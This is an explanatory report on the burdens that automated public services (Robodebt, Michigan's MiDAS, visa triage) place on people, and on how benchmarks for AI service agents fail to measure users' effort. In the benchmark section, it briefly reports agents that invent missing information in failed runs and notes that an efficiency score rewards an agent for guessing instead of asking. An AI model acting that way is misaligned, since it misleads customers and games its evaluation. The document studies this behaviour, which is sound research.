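| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| Explaining the difference | An official checked the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient had to explain it online |
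| Getting pay details | An official required them from the employer | The recipient had to find them |
| Dealing with missing details | Officials sometimes averaged income, often with the recipient's agreement | The software averaged income automatically |

An official could compel an employer to hand over payroll records, but a former employee could only ask for them. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to reveal that they had been on benefits. The department wanted details from as far back as five years, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

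Many people never started looking for evidence. The department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. When someone didn't reply, the software treated this as a failure to explain, averaged the person's income and raised a debt.

Some people who replied fared no better. The letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings for the period. If the total was right, they confirmed it without being warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

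According to the Commission, officials also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, so that recipients would have to respond online.

### Savings as the measure of success

Ministers expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through income matching. Meeting that target depended on keeping recipients away from staff. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. Neither figure reflects the time a recipient spends searching for payslips, and a false debt adds to the savings if she pays it. The pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

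Automation also made it worthwhile for the department to pursue much weaker cases. In an example with invented numbers, a review by an official costs $200, an automated letter costs $2, and a file has a 10% chance of revealing a $500 debt. The expected recovery is $50, so the department would lose money on the official's review but gain $48 from the letter. If the recipient needs a day to answer and values that day at $150, the letter costs the two of them $152 in total to transfer an expected $50 to the department. In late 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year.

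The promised savings did not materialise. The department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The Commission thought the 20,000 files reviewed in each earlier year had probably already yielded most of the money owed. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, so it took back part of the burden it had shifted to recipients.

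### Refunds and compensation

People could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members set debts aside because averaging could not prove them. The department then corrected those cases but kept using averaging to raise debts against other people. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser told it that the method could not establish a debt without further evidence.

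*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, gives the latest figures. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It has since agreed to refund what people had paid and cancel the rest. A settlement in 2021 added about $112 million, and the one the court approved in June 2026 provides another $475 million in compensation.

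The government has conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion in hiding the scheme's legal problems. Class action members later claimed that senior officials had committed misfeasance, meaning that they knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. The parties settled, so that claim never went to trial.

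Claiming compensation can also require paperwork. People from whom the government recovered money on a false debt can receive $1,750 without evidence, but many who paid nothing must show a loss to receive $1,000. Larger claims require a detailed account and supporting evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of those payments. The administrator has reason to ask for proof because awards for psychiatric injury can reach $50,000. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed.

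Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants registered, fewer than a third of the number who had received unlawful debts. Some people may have had little to gain, while others may have missed the notice or wanted nothing more to do with the agency.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan used a rule-based system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud in their unemployment claims. It ran without human checks from October 2013 to August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. GovTech reports that the state agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people.

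Three sources give figures for the errors made by Michigan's automated unemployment claims system. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covers the state's first re-examination of the cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases in which staff had also played some part. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's figure for appeals.

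| Fraud findings | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Cases in the state's 2016 review | 93% |
| First 14,454 cases reviewed that had some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| Cases that people appealed | 92% |

Appeals are usually a poor guide to a system's overall error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. In Michigan, however, the state's own review produced almost the same figure. The error rate was much lower in cases with staff involvement, though nearly half of those findings were still wrong. These cases may have differed in other ways, so the table does not show how much the staff helped.

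The agency cited averaged wages as a reason for 72% of the reversals in that group. Michigan's employers reported wages quarterly, so averaging could make it look as if someone had earned money in weeks when she was out of work, much as it did in Australia.

The accused also had trouble defending themselves. An audit described in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. Some innocent people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. Open Minds adds that inadequate notices kept people from appealing in time.

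### Appeals against automated insurance decisions

In the pending case *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients' families allege that the American health insurer used a program called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care early, against doctors' advice. The program compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. A patient who loses coverage has to appeal, pay for the care herself or go without it. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

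The families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, but that more than 90% of the appealed denials are reversed. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would stand, and nobody would know how many were wrong. An insurer in that position could save a great deal of money through mistaken denials even if it lost nearly every appeal, just as a tiered complaints department saves money when customers give up.

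### The case for automated checks

Michigan had good reason to want better fraud detection. During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, mistakes and missed fraud in its unemployment programme cost an estimated $260 million, Michigan Public (2011) reported. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency put speed first. In April 2020 its leaders told the governor's office that they had to choose whether to pay quickly and risk overpayments, according to Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021). The state auditor estimated that overpayments came to $3.9 billion.

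Much of that money is hard to recover. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered, or about 2% of the estimated overpayments. Not every overpayment is fraud, but the low recovery rate shows why agencies prefer to check claims before they pay.

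However, checks before payment can leave honest claimants without money. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them. The 80% figure does not separate criminals whom the checks stopped from genuine claimants who were still waiting.

The amount of fraud also differs between programmes. The Australian inquiry heard evidence that welfare fraud there was minuscule, which makes it much harder to justify demanding proof from hundreds of thousands of people.

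### When claimants have proof but cannot use it

Interviews can uncover burdens in services that no inquiry has condemned. For *Universal Credit*, Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) interviewed 44 people in Scotland who received Britain's main working-age benefit. Employers report wages to the tax authority, and software uses those reports to adjust each month's benefit by fixed rules. If a report was wrong, the benefits department would not accept the claimant's payslips as proof, and she had to wait about two months for her employer and the tax authority to correct the data.

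One claimant, Tess, had her wages go unreported by her employer one month and reported at double the amount the next. She contacted the company, the tax authority and the benefits department, but could not get her payment recalculated and had to apply for an emergency grant. This was the third time an employer's mistake had reduced her benefit.

Correct data can cause trouble too. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so at least one of the 12 monthly assessment periods contains two. In that month the software treats her as if her income had doubled. Fiona, a claimant paid this way, did not know she would have to cover her own rent that month and fell £600 behind. Others struggled to budget because they saw the amount of each payment only five or six days before it arrived.

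The same automation can save people work. One claimant, Pete, preferred it to the older tax credits, which required him to estimate his income and keep updating the estimate. A wrong estimate could leave people in debt at the end of the year. For someone with a steady monthly wage, automatic reports may remove the task altogether. Bennett and colleagues found participants through food banks, community centres and other charities, and 20 of the 44 had disabilities, so their interviews are not a good guide to how many of the 5.9 million recipients experience an error. They are a good guide to what happens after one.

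### Waiting for a visa

Canada processes temporary visa applications with the help of a decision tree, a model that sorts them through a series of simple tests derived from past cases. The model can find a routine applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone. An officer makes the final decision on every application without seeing the model's analysis. This is much safer than Robodebt, because a case the model does not approve goes to an officer instead of becoming an accusation that the applicant must disprove.

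Applicants still face long waits and refusals that they do not understand. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared official documents about the model with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration in *Is This Not Enough?*. About 5% of the posts dealt specifically with these visas. One user said a friend had been refused a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient". He had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours, and the letter did not specify how much would have been enough. Another user was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. Their first application had failed, and she had to decide whether to try again or wait until the next year.

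Users discussing delays reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, though one had just received a decision after 270. They compared dates to estimate when their own decisions might come.

Uncertainty is a burden on top of the wait. Suppose one visa office always takes 200 days, and another takes either 100 or 300 with equal probability. Both average 200 days. But someone who must be sure of having a visa before her wedding has to apply 300 days ahead at the second office, and she won't know until day 100 which wait she has. The average processing time does not reflect this difference. In its own assessment, the Canadian government rated the model's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", and Das and colleagues argue that such assessments neglect the harm done by waiting.

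The posts do not show that the model made anyone wait longer. Das and colleagues argue that its benefits go mainly to routine applicants, who get the quickest decisions. Complex applications might also move faster if officers spend the saved time on them, but the study has no processing times for the two groups. People who received a visa without difficulty have little reason to post about it. Exchanging advice can also slow processing, because applicants who tailor their papers to rumours about the criteria give officers more to verify.

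### Relatives, strangers and paid brokers

When an agency replaces staff with self-service, some of the remaining work falls on people who are neither staff nor applicants. For *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service*, Rydén and de Andrade (2023) carried out 24 interviews and 24 observations in Norwegian and Brazilian benefit offices. Norwegian visitors whom staff had sent to computer terminals asked relatives, other visitors, security guards and the researcher for help.

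In Brazil, professional brokers offered to deal with the agency for a fee. One described his work as charity, but expected clients to pay a tithe to the church once their benefit arrived. Someone at a Brazilian office said booking an appointment had taken 20 calls because the system kept failing. A daughter who spends an evening on her father's application also carries part of the administrative burden, but a questionnaire given only to him about his own time would not record hers.

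These findings are preliminary, and many of the interviews were short. They also took place in offices, so they missed people who had applied successfully from home. One Norwegian visitor had found the online form easy but came in because she still needed to talk to someone. Heggertveit and Hofmann (2026), in *From Design To Distress*, likewise conclude from research in Norway between 2021 and 2025 that limited digital skills and technical faults explain only part of the burden, and that organisational routines and the way people deal with one another add to it.

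### Checking a language model's answers

A language model might provide some of this help without people having to pay or ask a favour. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* reports interviews with ten applicants for American food aid, each of whom had been rejected at least once. The participants tried a prototype chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a food aid policy manual. They thought it explained decisions clearly and could spare them an hour on hold, and one liked being able to ask questions all day without imposing on anyone. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 3.9 for its potential to reduce learning costs, 3.85 for psychological costs and 3.5 for compliance costs.

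The chatbot also created new work. One participant would have checked its answers on an official website and then called the benefits office, which would have put her back in the telephone queue. She would also have called to ask whether it was safe to give the chatbot a case number. Five of the ten participants accepted its answers without checking, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. If they had relied on a wrong answer in a real application, they might have lost benefits or had to apply again.

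Some participants feared that AI would apply the rules more strictly than a person would. One recalled a caseworker who had suggested another way to prove his housing costs when he had no lease. But another said a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars, and she expected AI to be more neutral.

The study is a small test of first impressions. Nine of the ten participants had a university or professional degree, all came from a Reddit forum, and none used the chatbot for a real application. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4o. A more accurate model makes it safer to skip checking its answers, but an applicant who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one still has to decide whether to trust what it says. One participant wanted the chatbot to show where in the regulations each answer came from, which would let an applicant check the answer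 without calling the office.

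## What benchmarks for AI service agents record about the user

Developers usually test an AI service agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks in a simulated company, before they let it talk to customers. A benchmark can log every message and database change in thousands of conversations, so it could measure much of the work that an agent leaves to the user. But most benchmarks score only whether the agent solved the problem.

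### How a service-agent benchmark works

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) describes the usual parts of a benchmark for service agents. The agent gets the company's rulebook, called a policy, and software commands, called tools, for looking up and changing records in a database of customers, products and orders. Each task specifies the starting state of the database, what the customer wants and how the agent should respond. A second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer by following private instructions. In many benchmarks, a program then checks whether the database ended in the right state.

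*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company to an earlier benchmark that covered an airline and a shop. Its simulated customers have a mock phone and 30 tools for operating it, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off. The agent can change the company's records but has to talk the customer through any step on the phone. In these tasks, success depends only on the final state, such as whether mobile data works again. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost, which was about six cents per task with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

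A check of the final state is stricter than the SSA's count of callers served, since it would count a call that left a payment missing as a failure. But it ignores how much work the customer did. Suppose a customer has no mobile data because her phone is in airplane mode. One agent asks her to look at the top of the screen, learns that the airplane symbol is showing, and tells her how to turn it off. Another has her restart the phone, disconnect her VPN and run a speed test before checking for airplane mode. Both agents score 1 because her data works in the end. The designers already know how many actions each task needs (an average of six for faults with picture messages, and at most twelve), so they could compare this with what the customer did, but the telecom score doesn't include that comparison.

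τ²-bench can show whether an agent fails some kinds of customer more often. In some tasks the simulated user plays a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, gets confused by step-by-step instructions and needs constant reassurance. Agents tended to solve fewer of her problems than those of a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with her phone. But when an agent does solve the librarian's problem, the score is the same however many anxious questions she had to ask.

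The scores from 2025 are out of date. GPT-4.1 then solved 34% of the telecom tasks on a single try, but by May 2026 *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) described models that had nearly saturated the benchmark. This makes the omission more serious, because when almost every run succeeds, the success rate hardly distinguishes between agents, even though they still differ in how they complete the tasks.

Newer benchmarks have mostly made the tasks harder, more varied or more reliable. *A Matter of TASTE* generates harder tasks, on which the same models do worse. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, and a conversation ends when the simulated user indicates that it has what it wanted or that the request is outside the service's scope. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), agents search a company's documents and can find actions in them to delegate to the user. A test of task completion does not show whether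 delegating was necessary or merely convenient for the agent. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that the original benchmark still contains some unsolvable tasks, though Koren and colleagues note that the original's latest edition, τ³-bench, fixes earlier faults.

### RideWay and the cost of an extra turn

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, built *RideWay*, a benchmark that can give successful runs different scores. Its 58 tasks are requests that Didi's customers might make, such as a ride with several errands on the way to the airport. The researchers ran 24 models three times on each task, in Chinese, with GPT-4.1 simulating the user. A panel of three other language models judged whether each run had succeeded. A person who checked 75 of the verdicts agreed with 91% of them.

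A complicated trip needs more conversation than a simple one, so the researchers first measured how much each task requires. People took the agent's place, talked to the same simulated user and used the same tools. The median number of tool calls they made and messages they sent became the task's reference floors, which average 7.5 tool calls and 9.1 turns. A turn here is one message from the agent to the user. An agent loses points only for what it does beyond the floors. If it makes t excess tool calls and takes u excess turns, its score is

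U = S × 0.8838^t × 0.7829^u

where S is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful run with no excess scores 1. Each excess tool call removes about 12% of the remaining score, and each excess turn about 22%.

The two discounts come from human judgements. Annotators read pairs of successful runs at the same task and chose the more efficient one, which gave 320 choices over 44 tasks. Han and colleagues assumed that a run has an inefficiency score C = at + bu, where t is the number of excess tool calls and u the number of excess turns, and that a reader prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)). The best fit to the choices was a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448, and the discounts are e^(−a) and e^(−b). An excess turn therefore counts about twice as much as an excess tool call, though the data are compatible with a ratio from 1.4 to 3. If two runs differ only by one excess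 turn, the model predicts that 56% of readers will prefer the shorter run, rising to 73% if they differ by four.

Two successful runs from the paper show how the formula works.

| Task | What went wrong | Excess tool calls | Excess turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport pickup | The user twice told the agent to handle it, but the agent asked about the same address three more times | 1 | 7 | 0.16 |
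| Ride to a McDonald's | The agent searched for five wrong places before using the destination the user had given, and retried bookings | 18 | 0 | 0.11 |

The airport run scores 0.8838 × 0.7829⁷, or 0.16. A benchmark that records only success would give both runs a 1. RideWay scores both much lower, but it ranks the airport run, where the agent repeatedly sent the customer unnecessary messages, above the McDonald's run, where the agent sent none. If the score counted only turns, the airport run would get 0.18 and the McDonald's run 1.

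A company has reason to care about all 18 tool calls, because it pays for them. The customer notices them only if they delay the answer, and RideWay does not measure delay. The score is therefore closer to a measure of the whole service's efficiency than of the user's burden. This fits the annotators' instructions, which were to pick the run with fewer detours, whether these were redundant tool calls or avoidable conversation. The annotators could read both. They were employees and interns aged 18 to 35 whose jobs included labelling data, and they were not using the service as customers.

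The shape of the discount is also questionable. The first excess turn takes 22 points off a perfect score of 100, but the seventh takes off only 5, even though a customer who has already answered six needless questions may well find the seventh the most annoying.

### How well the score matches human judgement

To test the formula, Han and colleagues collected 80 more choices on 14 tasks they had not used to set the discounts. The annotator preferred one run in 75 of these choices.

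| How the two runs differed | Pairs | Choices the score predicted |
|---|---|---|
| By more than three excess turns | 41 | 100% |
| By one to three excess turns | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only in tool calls | 22 | 50% |
| All pairs | 75 | 78.7% |

The score correctly predicted 90.6% of choices in the 53 pairs where the number of turns differed, but nearly all of that success came from pairs with large differences. Adding excess turns and tool calls with equal weight predicted 77.3% of choices across all 75 pairs, only one pair fewer than the score. The results are good evidence that people regard a much longer conversation as less efficient, but little evidence on whether a turn is worth two tool calls.

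When runs differed only in tool calls, the score favored the run with fewer calls, but the annotator preferred that run in only 11 of 22 cases. The annotator's preferences were not random, because a second annotator agreed with the first on 78% of such pairs. They depended on the purpose of the calls. In one task, a customer who had asked for a non-smoking male driver changed the time of her trip. One agent rebooked with five calls and lost her preference, while another made ten calls, including checks, and kept it. The annotator preferred the second run, but the score ranked it lower. In all 11 cases where the score and the annotator disagreed, the extra calls were mainly checks of this kind.

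A penalty on tool calls can therefore encourage an agent to shift work onto the customer. The careless agent made five fewer calls, but the customer would have had to notice the mistake and ask for another driver.

The benchmark shows differences between models that success rates don't capture. MiMo v2.5 Pro completed 87% of its runs, more than any other model, but ranked only tenth on the efficiency score. On the 14 test tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88% of runs, but their successful runs scored an average of 0.80 and 0.69, respectively. About two-thirds of the 496 successful runs in the comparisons contained at least one excess turn. Those runs were chosen partly to show contrasts, so the share among all successful runs may differ.

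This ranking, from September 2026, is only a rough guide. GPT-5.5 came first, but the highest-ranked model it reliably beats is in 14th place. Han and colleagues also left out models that reason in private before they answer, including the reasoning version of GPT-5.5, because hidden deliberation cannot be compared with visible turns and tool calls. RideWay therefore cannot show whether such models ask the customer less because they work out more for themselves, or whether they keep the customer waiting while they think.

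### When a question is worth asking

A penalty for extra turns also gives an agent a reason to guess. Suppose an agent has already reached the floor for turns and is unsure which airport terminal the customer needs. If it asks, it loses 22% of its score, whereas if it guesses, it loses its whole score but only if the guess is wrong. To maximize its expected score, it should guess whenever the chance of a mistake is below about 22%. Few travellers would accept a one-in-five risk of arriving at the wrong terminal to avoid a single question. Han and colleagues warn that an efficiency score can discourage useful clarification, and recommend using it alongside measures of correctness, user control and satisfaction.

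Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *AppWorld-UL* by designing tasks in which they know what the agent has to ask. The 516 tasks involve nine simulated everyday apps, including services like Amazon and Spotify. The researchers took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them so that it has to consult the user. In one, the user wants to email a friend her note about workouts, but she has two such notes. In others, the request is impossible as stated, or the user wants to approve a step before the agent takes it.

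Because the researchers created the gaps, they can calculate recall, the share of the necessary questions that the agent asked, and precision, the share of its questions that were necessary. If a task requires two questions and an agent asks both and three others, its recall is 100% and its precision 40%. If a second agent asks only one question, and it is a necessary one, its recall is 50% and its precision 100%. Counting questions alone, with fewer being better, would rank the second agent higher, although it lacks information it needs.

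In successful runs, agents asked all the necessary questions, and 80% to 91% of the questions they asked were necessary. In failed runs, they asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and only 40% to 47% of the questions they asked were necessary. Some of the agents that failed never noticed the problem, some invented the missing information, and some asked questions too vague for the user to answer.

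GPT-5.5 completed 42% of the tasks under normal conditions, 78% when it had all the user's answers in advance, and 13% when the simulated user refused to tell it anything. The best agent in the July 2026 results used Claude Opus 4.7 and completed 49%.

The main score in AppWorld-UL requires the agent to ask every necessary question but does not penalise unnecessary ones. Chen and colleagues chose this because a task can have several valid solutions, and an agent should not lose points for a reasonable question that the designers had not thought of. This protects users from guesses but not from needless questions. About 40% of the best agent's questions were not on the list of necessary ones. The simulated user responds to such questions by telling the agent to decide for itself, and the agent can still get full marks. RideWay has the opposite weakness, because it can reward an agent for asking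 too few questions.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the number of questions is a poor measure of burden. Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When one conversation contained more questions, they judged its questions more burdensome in 91% of their answers, but found the conversation more tiring overall in only 63%. When both contained the same number, they found a conversation more tiring if its questions had not been worth asking. A user may welcome a request to confirm a $2,000 payment, but a question about something she has already explained is annoying even if it takes two seconds to answer.

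### Effort in voice calls

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents in 3,825 simulated conversations, most of them calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel platform, a health service or a delivery company. It compared the number of tool calls each agent made with the ideal number for the task, and labeled any excess "over-effort" and any shortfall "under-effort".

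Four of the five agents did too much in at least half of their calls in each business. The fifth, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic, usually did too little. It completed only about 1% of tasks, although it ignored over 95% of background distractions and took turns in conversation reasonably well. A score based on conversational skill alone would have placed it near the top.

Across the agents and businesses, the share of calls with under-effort had a correlation of −0.85 with the success rate. Some of this correlation is expected, because an agent that doesn't use its tools cannot change a booking. These measures describe the agent's effort, not the caller's. If a woman spent 15 minutes repeating her policy number to an agent that never looked it up, DuplexWorld would record that as too little effort by the agent.

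Callers risk having to repeat themselves on the phone. The agents misheard about one in six of the passwords, account numbers and other credentials that callers spoke. DuplexWorld uses another language model to rate repetition, lost information and the quality of questions, but this rating doesn't affect whether a call counts as a success.

In one part of the benchmark, however, the user's effort does affect success. The agent has to guide a pedestrian to a building by phone. It has a map but cannot see which way she is facing. A run passes only if she arrives and has walked at most a third further than the shortest route. In the runs with realistic background noise, she arrived 51% of the time, but only 26% of runs passed, so about half of the arrivals failed because she had walked too far. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got her there in 98% of its runs and passed in 49%. In one run with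 another agent, she walked 19 blocks when 7 would have been enough.

*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) proposes a method, TRACE, that counts more of the caller's work. TRACE plays the same recordings to an agent with and without added noise, then counts the extra turns and repeated information the caller has to supply. It reports premature replies separately, so an agent cannot appear faster by interrupting people. This measures how much work the agent's mishearing adds, but not how tiresome the caller finds that work.

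### What simulated users do not go through

All these benchmarks depend on how well a language model imitates a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably. An agent that seldom encounters irritated or disorganised customers in testing may do worse with them in real use, or demand more of them.

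The choice of simulator can change the results considerably. When Bhosale and colleagues changed only the model playing the caller, the voice agent's success rate ranged from 27% to 58%. With 45 conversations for each model, some of that range is chance, but it is larger than many differences between competing agents. Chen and colleagues got more stable results by restricting what the simulated user could reveal. Success rates ranged only from 39% to 45% across three models, and just 4 of the 312 replies they checked were wrong.

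The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do retail tasks from the original τ-bench. Simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately. A company that tests only with simulated customers could therefore miss a burden that falls mainly on these speakers.

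A simulated user does none of the work a real person would do to answer an agent, even if it writes exactly what that person would write. If an agent asks for an order number, the simulated user can copy it from its instructions, while a real customer may have to search through months of email. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user's brother has sent her money for some shopping, but the amount does not match the prices. When the agent points this out, the simulated user replies that it will ask the brother, and in the same message reports that he forgot an item. A real person might have to wait until her brother finished work, then find the conversation with the agent again and explain where she had left off.

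Simulated users are also more patient than real ones, as Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent asks seven unnecessary questions in every conversation, and 5% of the remaining customers give up at each one, about 30% will leave before the end. An agent that solves 90% of problems for simulated users who never leave would solve only about 63% for real customers. The 5% is invented, but millions of people hung up on the SSA's automated system before completing a task, so losses on this scale are plausible.

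The benchmarks also record little about the user's time. RideWay leaves out the delay before each reply. In DuplexWorld, a separate score covers the timing of replies, but the tools respond instantly, so the agent isn't penalized for a search that would keep a real caller on the line for a minute. Most tasks end with the conversation. If an agent correctly approves a refund, the check of the final state records a success. The customer may still spend ten days wondering whether the money will arrive, but the agent isn't penalized for failing to tell her when to expect it unless the task specifically requires that. These tasks also leave out the call a customer might make the following week because the answer was incomplete.

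Researchers have tried to estimate effort from the conversation itself. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) counts tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It uses the user's tokens to estimate the effort of writing and the agent's tokens to estimate the effort of reading. Tokens are easy to count, and the measure would penalise an agent that buries its answer in five paragraphs. By the paper's own account, it misses frustration, mental strain and the work of checking whether an answer is right. It also counts a two-word reply such as "it's broken" as almost no effort, even if the user spent an hour finding that out.

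An AI agent in the user's role may still show which tasks are laborious. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, gave six people and several AI agents the same 84 tasks in text-based computer programs. Tasks that required more keystrokes from people generally required more from the agents too, and tasks that took people longer also tended, less strongly, to take the agents more reasoning. But the agents' results were poor predictors of which tasks people would fail, even when overall success rates were similar. If the same is true of customer service, a company could use simulated customers to find needlessly long procedures, but it would have to watch real customers to learn where they get stuck.

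## Ways to measure and price users' time, effort and uncertainty

Researchers can estimate how long a task takes users, watch them attempt it, question them afterwards or ask how they spent their day. The results can differ by a factor of two or more. Putting a price on the time requires further judgments, such as whether a minute on hold is worse than a minute of conversation.

### Burden hours

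The US government publishes an estimate of the time people spend on its paperwork. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must first estimate the "burden hours" involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) gives the formula as the number of respondents times the number of responses each gives per year times the average time per response. If 2 million people fill in a form twice a year and take 30 minutes each time, the total is 2 million burden hours a year. Those 30 minutes should include reading the instructions and looking for the information needed.

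The public spent 10.5 billion hours on federal paperwork in fiscal 2023, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024). The Treasury, which includes the Internal Revenue Service, accounted for 6.7 billion of those hours. The Washington Examiner's *DOGE target* later found 12.3 billion hours in the budget office's running inventory.

Total paperwork hours are a poor guide to whether agencies are making life easier. The total rose by 159 million hours in fiscal 2023, but agencies' own decisions added only 16 million and new laws 49 million. Forms that agencies dropped, or whose approval lapsed, reduced it by 77 million. The largest change was 171 million hours added by "adjustments", in which the form stays the same but more people fill it in or the agency decides its earlier estimate was wrong. The Social Security Administration's own decisions cut its paperwork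 by 12.5 million hours, or 9%, but adjustments added 23.8 million, so its total went up.

The budget office maintains that burden hours are imprecise as absolute figures but can measure changes reliably. That requires careful, consistent estimates, which agencies have not always produced. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), by the office that audits the government for Congress, examined 200 requests from four agencies with very large burdens. One request overstated the time by more than 12 million hours, and another understated the burden by as much as $270 million. Only six recorded consulting the public about the hours beyond the official notices. The tax service did survey taxpayers for its two largest collections, but agencies without data often relied on professional judgement.

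Burden hours also cover some kinds of burden much better than others. GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025) reviewed 51 requests that account for 99% of the estimated hours people spend on forms to get or keep federal benefits. All 51 included compliance costs, ten included psychological costs and two included learning costs. Only one gave an estimate of the minutes people needed to learn about the programme and work out whether they qualified. The entries on psychological costs were mostly about sensitive questions or privacy worries.

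In 2022, the budget office told agencies to describe all three costs, but it does not ask for learning or psychological costs in its instructions for the document they submit. GAO recommended changing the instructions, and in September 2025 the budget office told GAO it was still reviewing the recommendation.

### Following a person through the process

Sunstein proposed the sludge audit as a method for finding needless friction. An organisation goes through a process as a user would. The auditor can time each step, list the documents it requires, note what happens when something goes wrong, and ask whether the step is necessary.

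For a US programme that provides food to mothers and young children, the Department of Agriculture's burden-hour estimate assumed that an applicant spends 10 minutes collecting documents, 20 minutes travelling and 35 minutes at the clinic. An auditor would also ask what happens to applicants who arrive without one of the documents. If, hypothetically, one in five had to come back and spend another 55 minutes travelling and at the clinic, the average would rise only from 65 to 76 minutes, but each applicant who came back would spend two hours. An audit could establish the real proportion, and might also find that the clinic could accept a photograph of the missing document.

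*I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (Hosamane, Walters and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method without calling it a sludge audit. The researchers watched 15 people with severe sight loss carry out six tasks on Facebook or X, such as reporting an abusive post, and sorted the difficulties into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Participants had trouble finding the controls, navigating inconsistent page layouts, understanding what an action would do, and checking whether it had worked. Trouble at one step often made the next one harder. The researchers point out that earlier accessibility checks had listed faults such as unlabelled buttons without following anyone through the whole process.

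A designer can learn from this kind of study exactly what to fix, but not how many users have the problem. The sessions lasted two to more than three hours, which limits how many people researchers can observe. Most participants had used a screen reader for years, so beginners might have fared worse. The study used dummy accounts and placeholders instead of real abuse, which was kinder to the participants, but someone reporting a genuine threat would probably find the process more stressful.

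### Questionnaires

With a questionnaire, researchers can reach far more people and ask about stress or confusion directly. The User Burden Scale, a general questionnaire about software, has six parts covering difficulty of use, physical effort, time, mental and emotional strain, privacy and money. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports that the scale's creators found that people who reported a higher total burden were much more likely to abandon a technology.

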